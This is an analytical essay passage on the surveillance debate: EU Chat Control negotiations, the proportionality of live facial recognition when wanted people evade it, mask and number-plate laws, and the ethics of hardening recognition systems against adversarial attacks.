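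Other child-protection groups have put more weight on the harm of not searching. In February, the IWF (2026), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and 108 other organisations asked the EU for a strong law. The EU's temporary permission for companies to voluntarily search messages expired in April. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026), which cites a letter signed by over 245 organisations, described this as Europe switching its detection off.

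### What remains of the EU proposal

The proposal has narrowed since 2022. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), in November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the obligation to scan all private messages and supported voluntary scanning instead. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that security experts welcomed the removal of mandatory detection on devices but still opposed voluntary scanning.

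*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes the negotiations up to late November 2026. A new temporary regulation, adopted in July, permits voluntary scanning until April 2028 but does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. At least nine countries wanted to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. The Parliament wanted searches limited to known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the Parliament's negotiators insist that a judge give this approval.

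A leak on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. On the same day, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December but still disagree on the main points.

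The obligation to scan disappeared from the proposal, but the scientists' repeated warnings about attacks may not be the reason. Their letters also objected to weakening encryption and searching everybody's messages, and the negotiators' recorded positions are much closer to those objections. According to the anoni.net summary, France's representative presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament. The Parliament would still allow searches for known images, which rely on the kind of matching that attackers can evade. Its main conditions concern who may be searched and who must approve the search.

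Lawmakers could, without contradiction, worry about attacks on matching done on phones while accepting the same matching on servers, where the software is harder to study. The warnings may also have persuaded some of them that scanning would achieve too little to justify the loss of privacy. But the public record does not show that any government or parliamentary group changed its position because the hashes were easy to fool.

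## Is fragility a good reason to restrict surveillance?

Adversarial fragility has played little part in most decisions to restrict surveillance, but critics could have relied on it more. Even if targets who prepare can evade a camera, it still scans everyone else who walks past. Evasion reduces the camera's benefits without reducing the intrusion, so a deployment that seemed proportionate when nobody tried to evade it may not be once people do.

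### The proportionality argument

Police forces already have to weigh benefits against intrusion. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial at London railway stations, requires the officer who authorises a deployment to explain why it is necessary and proportionate. The officer must also consider whether ordinary policing, a shorter deployment or fewer cameras would achieve the same aim. The argument from evasion adds something to this exercise:

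1. Live facial recognition intrudes on everyone it scans, and the police have no interest in nearly all of them.
2. The main justification for the intrusion is that the cameras find people on a watchlist.
3. Those people have a motive to evade the cameras, and some of them can.
4. The police should therefore count only the people they will still find after targets have adapted, but count the intrusion on everybody.

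Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a set of cameras and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of those 100, and one in every 1,000 other people triggers a false alert. (These figures are invented.) If nobody tries to evade the cameras, the system finds 90 wanted people and raises about 100 false alerts. If 30 of the wanted people evade it completely, the system recognises 90% of the other 70, which is 63. The number of false alerts stays the same, so the share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 39%:

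$$\frac{90}{90+100}\approx 47\%,\qquad \frac{63}{63+100}\approx 39\% .$$

The police now scan about 1,590 people for each wanted person they find, up from about 1,110.

Whether this makes the deployment disproportionate depends on how good the case for it was. Suppose that the benefits were worth $M$ times the costs when nobody evaded the cameras, and that finding any wanted person is worth the same. If a share $s$ of the wanted people evade, the ratio falls to $M(1-s)$, and the costs exceed the benefits once

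$$s>1-\frac{1}{M}.$$

If the benefits were twice as great as the harms, the deployment would stop being worthwhile only if more than half of the wanted people evaded it. If they were only 1.25 times as great, evasion by more than a fifth would be enough. Nobody can put an exact figure on $M$, because it compares arrests with lost privacy, but evasion matters most where the benefits only slightly outweigh the harms.

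The harm from evasion also depends on who evades. If the 30 evaders account for 80% of the danger that the 100 wanted people pose, the system finds 30% fewer people but loses 80% of its benefit. This is a serious problem for a deployment meant to stop terrorists, who are likely to prepare, but a smaller one for a deployment meant to find people who have missed a court date.

How far the share of correct alerts falls depends on the false-alert rate, and one in 1,000 is much higher than the rates police now report. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police test in London with estimated rates of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000 people and 0.002% for a watchlist of 1,000. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports a Metropolitan Police figure of 0.0003% for more than three million faces. The table applies these rates to the same example.

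| Source of the false-alert rate | False alerts per 100,000 people | Correct alerts if nobody evades | Correct alerts if 30 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 | 47% | 39% |
| 2022 test, watchlist of 10,000 | 17 | 84% | 79% |
| 2022 test, watchlist of 1,000 | 2 | 98% | 97% |
| Metropolitan Police | 0.3 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

At the rates in the last two rows, evasion hardly affects how much officers can trust an alert. Almost all of the loss comes from the 27 people they fail to find.

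Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported an error rate of 0.00065%, based on nine wrong alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. Dividing the wrong alerts by all the faces scanned gives a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, which is tiny. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to divide by the number of alerts instead. The police say the trial led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong.

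British courts have not yet had to consider evasion as part of proportionality. Holgate and Farbey (2026) emphasise that the claimants in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* raised no issue of proportionality, though they did point out that most people whose faces the cameras process are not suspects. The judgment describes safeguards that a force could cite to argue that the intrusion is small. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and it blurs their faces on officers' screens.

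### How many wanted people prepare?

The police can reply that many wanted people do nothing to avoid the cameras. The 173 arrests in Croydon came from 24 operations at two fixed sites, one at each end of the high street. One woman arrested there had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Presumably she had reason to avoid the police but didn't know about the cameras or didn't expect them to recognise her.

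The London-wide figures also show that the cameras find people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports a total of more than 2,100 arrests by April 2026.

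A system does not have to catch everyone to be useful. In the invented example, the police still find 63 people they might otherwise have missed. Similarly, looking for fingerprints is worthwhile even though burglars can wear gloves. But the comparison is less helpful for judging intrusion, because looking for fingerprints at a burgled house doesn't involve checking everyone in the street.

Arrest figures leave out anyone who evaded the cameras, so a police force would have to estimate the number of misses another way. It could add volunteers to a test watchlist and send them past the cameras, some in disguise. The Metropolitan Police have not released their full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

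The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. This is weak evidence that recognition works, because British Transport Police also saw crime fall during their deployments, even though their system had not correctly identified anybody. They attributed the fall to wider police activity and the presence of more officers.

The lack of arrests in that trial isn't good evidence that people evaded the cameras. Between February and July 2026, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at stations, at a cost of about £320,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system produced one false match and led to no arrests. At Croydon's arrest rate, it would have led to about 184. But *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) says the force had used a short list of serious offences and set a high threshold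 for a match. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed them even though they wore no disguise. Officers at the stations made 13 arrests by ordinary means, but these don't show whether the system missed anyone, because those people may not have been on the watchlist.

Surveillance can succeed even when its target stays away, if the aim is to keep him out. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, says shops want offenders to stay out, while police are trying to catch them (Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). If a banned football fan sees a warning sign at a station and goes home, the cameras have enforced the ban, but a man wanted for rape who does the same is still at large.

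### A mask or a computed pattern?

Critics of laboratory research objected that real attackers had easier methods than computing a perturbation. The same objection should apply to people who want to avoid surveillance. They have a much clearer motive than a hypothetical vandal who puts stickers on stop signs, but they can wear a mask, look down or take another street. For many of them, a mask will work better than a computer-generated pattern.

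Petrelli and colleagues asked what people would do if they did not want a camera to recognise them, without first considering how the software worked. Their designers produced 120 ideas and tested 50 in the laboratory, where 19 defeated the system. The team turned these into seven disguises that people could make with few practical skills. The success rate comes from quick trials by the researchers themselves, so it is not an estimate of a wearer's chance of escaping a police camera. But the results support the view that people can evade recognition without using a model's gradients.

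Opponents of surveillance cannot treat the success of face paint or patterned clothing in simulations as evidence that criminals escape. Nor can supporters dismiss evasion just because nobody has caught a fugitive wearing an adversarial pattern, since the police lose just as much when a wanted person escapes by pulling up a scarf.

A mask defeats human officers too, so it gives the police no reason to prefer officers to cameras for recognising faces. A mask still counts in the proportionality argument, because an officer who watches a street does not measure the face of everyone in it. The argument depends on the share of wanted people who escape, whatever method they use. Adversarial fragility in the narrow sense adds to that share only when someone can't use a simpler method, perhaps because a mask would be illegal or would attract attention.

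Openness also makes evasion easier. British Transport Police put up signs at each deployment to tell the public about the cameras, but the signs also warn wanted people. Police would probably catch more of these people if they hid the cameras, but everyone else would lose the chance to avoid the scan. Trying to reduce evasion could therefore make surveillance more intrusive.

### Can surveillance both fail and work too well?

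Campaigners often say both that facial recognition does not work and that it is dangerously powerful. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) calls the rail trial's figures almost "laughable", then warns about their implications for rights and freedoms. Liberty, another British civil-liberties group, said in 2022 that the technology did not make people safer and still collected biometric data from everyone who passed, according to The Independent.

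These statements can both be true because they can refer to different people or conditions. A system may miss a masked fugitive and still identify an ordinary person whose face is uncovered. It may also perform badly on a crowded platform but well on a protester's photograph from social media. The campaigners would contradict themselves only if they said that the same system, used in the same way, both tracked certain people and could not recognise them.

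Better technology affects the two arguments differently, however. In a 2018 British police trial, only eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, according to the review by Petrelli and colleagues. The 2022 London test identified 89% of its subjects, though in good light and with a controlled group. Anyone who opposed the technology in 2018 only because most of its matches were wrong would now have much less reason to oppose it. The police can also answer an argument based on failure by buying a better system. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said in June 2026 that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports.

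An argument from rights does not weaken as the technology becomes more accurate. If people should be able to attend a protest without the state recording their presence, a more accurate camera threatens that right more. Accuracy can still affect a legal judgment about proportionality, because it increases the benefits a court weighs against the right. Performance is irrelevant only to someone who thinks no benefit could justify the intrusion.

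City A.M.'s *Moratoriums on facial recognition will do little to stem the tide* shows how easily arguments about error and abuse become mixed. It cites a study in which the police system failed 80% of the time, but says the root problem is the authorities' abuse of the technology. It concludes that bans on facial recognition alone would leave other forms of mass surveillance in place. If abuse is the root problem, the 80% figure is a reason for caution about a particular system but does little to support the article's main argument.

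Evidence of failure is still useful for persuading people who accept surveillance if it brings enough benefit. In a poll that Jaffer reports, 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half of all respondents wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. A company that sells facial verification commissioned the poll, so it had an interest in the results. The rail trial's lack of correct matches matters a great deal to people who want a clear benefit, though not to those who oppose the cameras on principle.

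### When the attacker is a protester

Security research usually treats the attacker as the person to stop. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can put researchers on the wrong side. A defence that stops a masked bank robber from evading facial recognition will also stop a masked protester, because the system cannot distinguish between them. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning impossible to deceive, it did not say who might try to deceive these systems or why.

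The paper describes three kinds of attack that could protect people. Photographers could alter their pictures of a protest before publishing them to keep software from identifying the protesters. A "membership inference" attack, which reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, could show someone whether a company had used their photograph, and perhaps help them take the company to court. An attack that extracts information from a lender's model might reveal that the model was using race or gender to make decisions. Hardening these systems against attack could prevent all three uses.

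Surveillance does endanger protesters. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting*, published in January 2025, reports that states increasingly use surveillance technology to prosecute activists and human rights defenders, often without a clear legal basis. The police ignored Glukhin's legal rights, and a disguise on the Moscow metro might have protected him better.

Albert and colleagues also worry that evasion will provoke more intrusive surveillance. They imagine an arms race at a peaceful protest:

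1. Protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, and the protesters switch to adversarial clothing.
3. The state hardens its system with a publicly available toolkit, and the protesters switch to 3D-printed adversarial glasses.
4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or by their gait, meaning the way they walk.

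The last step would leave everyone worse off, including people who never tried to evade anything, because it is harder to keep up a different walk than to cover your face. Albert and colleagues admit that the scenario may seem far-fetched. They cite research for each technique, but they do not show that any state has moved to gait recognition because of adversarial clothing. States also have other reasons to want it, such as identifying people who are facing away from a camera. The scenario is a reason to be careful about treating technical evasion as lasting protection, but it is weak evidence that evasion causes surveillance to escalate.

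The paper proposes duties for companies that sell machine-learning systems, modelled on efforts to control commercial spyware:

- They should apply the UN's principles on business and human rights, including transparency, checks on the likely effects of a sale, and remedies for people harmed.
- They should refuse customers with poor human rights records, and should not help any customer harden a system against people whose rights are at risk.
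- They should design products to make abuse harder, for example by logging how customers use a system and what attacks it faces, or by disabling it when they detect misuse.

Engineers would also have to ask how customers will use the products they secure, and whether there are adequate safeguards.

Refusing to harden a system for an abusive government is the most direct of these duties, but it works only if the government cannot get the same help elsewhere. The toolkit in the imaginary arms race was already public. Logging attacks on a police system could also backfire, because the records might identify protesters who tried to evade it. An outside body would need to hold those records or at least control access to them. Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary measures did little to stop serious abuses of spyware, which suggests that some of these duties would have to become law.

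### The case for hardening

One reason to harden recognition systems is that evasion can put people at risk. If a man wanted for rape can fool a camera, he may go on to attack someone else. A government that uses recognition under effective legal limits therefore has a good reason to want a system he cannot fool. Hardening can also protect innocent people from impersonation.

These two benefits come from preventing different attacks, and a vendor can provide one without the other. Raising the similarity threshold for a match makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. British Transport Police chose a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people, and accepted the risk of missing more people on the watchlist. A company worried about repression could offer protection against impersonation but decline to work on recognising masked or painted faces.

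Adversarial training would make both attacks harder, so it would probably not separate them so neatly. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which could lead to more wrongful stops. Those stops might outnumber the deliberate impersonations that the training prevented.

The known wrongful matches provide little evidence that hardening would help much. Thompson was stopped because the system confused him with his brother, who was on bail. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they still made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. No attacker caused the match, and better treatment after the alert would have helped Thompson more than a network trained to resist perturbations.

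Ordinary errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Even so, a force that hardens its system against attack should check both whether the change works and whether it makes errors more common for some groups.

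Hardening a surveillance system against adversarial attacks is easiest to defend where the law limits whom the police may search for and what they may do with a match. Without those limits, a more robust system gives the authorities more power over the people who most need to evade surveillance. Even where the limits exist, a vendor cannot be sure they will last, because a later government may keep the cameras and change the watchlist.

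### Laws against masks and hidden plates

A state can also make evasion a crime, which is cheaper than developing gait recognition. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to conceal one's identity in certain areas around protests (Byline Times, 2026). According to Liberty, a police inspector can designate such an area for up to 24 hours. The inspector must reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen, that it has involved or is likely to involve offences, and that the designation would help prevent or limit them.

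Police could already order people to remove disguises in some places. But a protester could comply, move to another area and put the mask back on, according to GB News' *Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison*. Under a new law, wearing a mask in a designated area can lead to a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. In September 2026, police banned masks at an anti-immigration rally and a counter-demonstration in southern England, according to AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests*.

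The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that some protesters were covering their faces to avoid criminal liability. This reason would apply even without facial recognition, since a mask also prevents witnesses and officers from identifying someone who throws a brick. But the law also makes facial recognition more effective, so any assessment of cameras at a protest should include the law's harms. For example, peaceful demonstrators who fear an employer or a foreign government also lose the protection of a mask.

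Outside such areas, people in England and Wales may generally cover their faces near police cameras or walk another way, according to Liberty's *Police use of facial recognition technology*, which predates the new offence. Avoiding a camera does not by itself give the police grounds to stop or search someone, but blocking its view of other people may be an offence. This distinction is reasonable because someone who covers their own face chooses only for themselves. Some places may add their own restrictions. Nottingham, for example, plans to introduce powers against the intimidating use of face coverings, according to *Nottingham cracks down on anti-social face coverings* (Eichler, 2026).

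Mask laws could make computed patterns more useful. Where masks are legal, they are simpler than a pattern and usually work better. Where they are illegal, a protester may want something that fools the camera but looks to an officer like an ordinary shirt. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the attacker needs a non-suspicious input. The shirt might still be illegal, since the offence covers items used to conceal identity, but an officer would find it harder to recognise as a disguise.

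Laws against obscured number plates are easier to justify than laws against masks. Drivers operate dangerous machines on public roads, and a plate lets a witness identify a car after a crash. Pedestrians do not normally have to display an identifying number. But plates now also let networks of cameras record where millions of cars have been.

Benn Jordan's clear license plate sticker confuses plate-reading software but leaves the plate readable to people. It would be legal under a law that banned only hiding plates from human eyes. California's broader ban protects legitimate uses of the cameras, such as finding stolen cars, but it also stops drivers from opting out of routine tracking. A legislature could keep the ban and limit how long the police may store the records, which would protect even drivers who don't know about the stickers.

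### Who is able to evade?

Evasion protects people unequally. Designing a computed pattern takes expertise, and buying one takes money. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) describes designers who sell privacy as a fashion trend. An organised criminal is more likely than a teenager at a first protest to have the money and motive to test a disguise properly.

Simple methods reduce this inequality but do not remove it. The disguises that Petrelli and colleagues tested were cheap to make, and taking another street costs nothing. But people who live beside the cameras or have to use a particular station cannot easily avoid them. A mask may also draw more police attention to some wearers than to others. Formally opting out can also be demanding. Albert and colleagues note that people who wanted to leave Clearview AI's face database had to send the company a picture of their government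 identification.

This inequality strengthens the proportionality argument. If the people with the most to hide are also the most able to evade surveillance, the remaining intrusion falls mainly on people the police had little reason to watch. The inequality also makes the freedom to evade a poor substitute for a legal limit. A rule restricting who may go on a watchlist protects everyone who passes the camera, including people who never noticed it.
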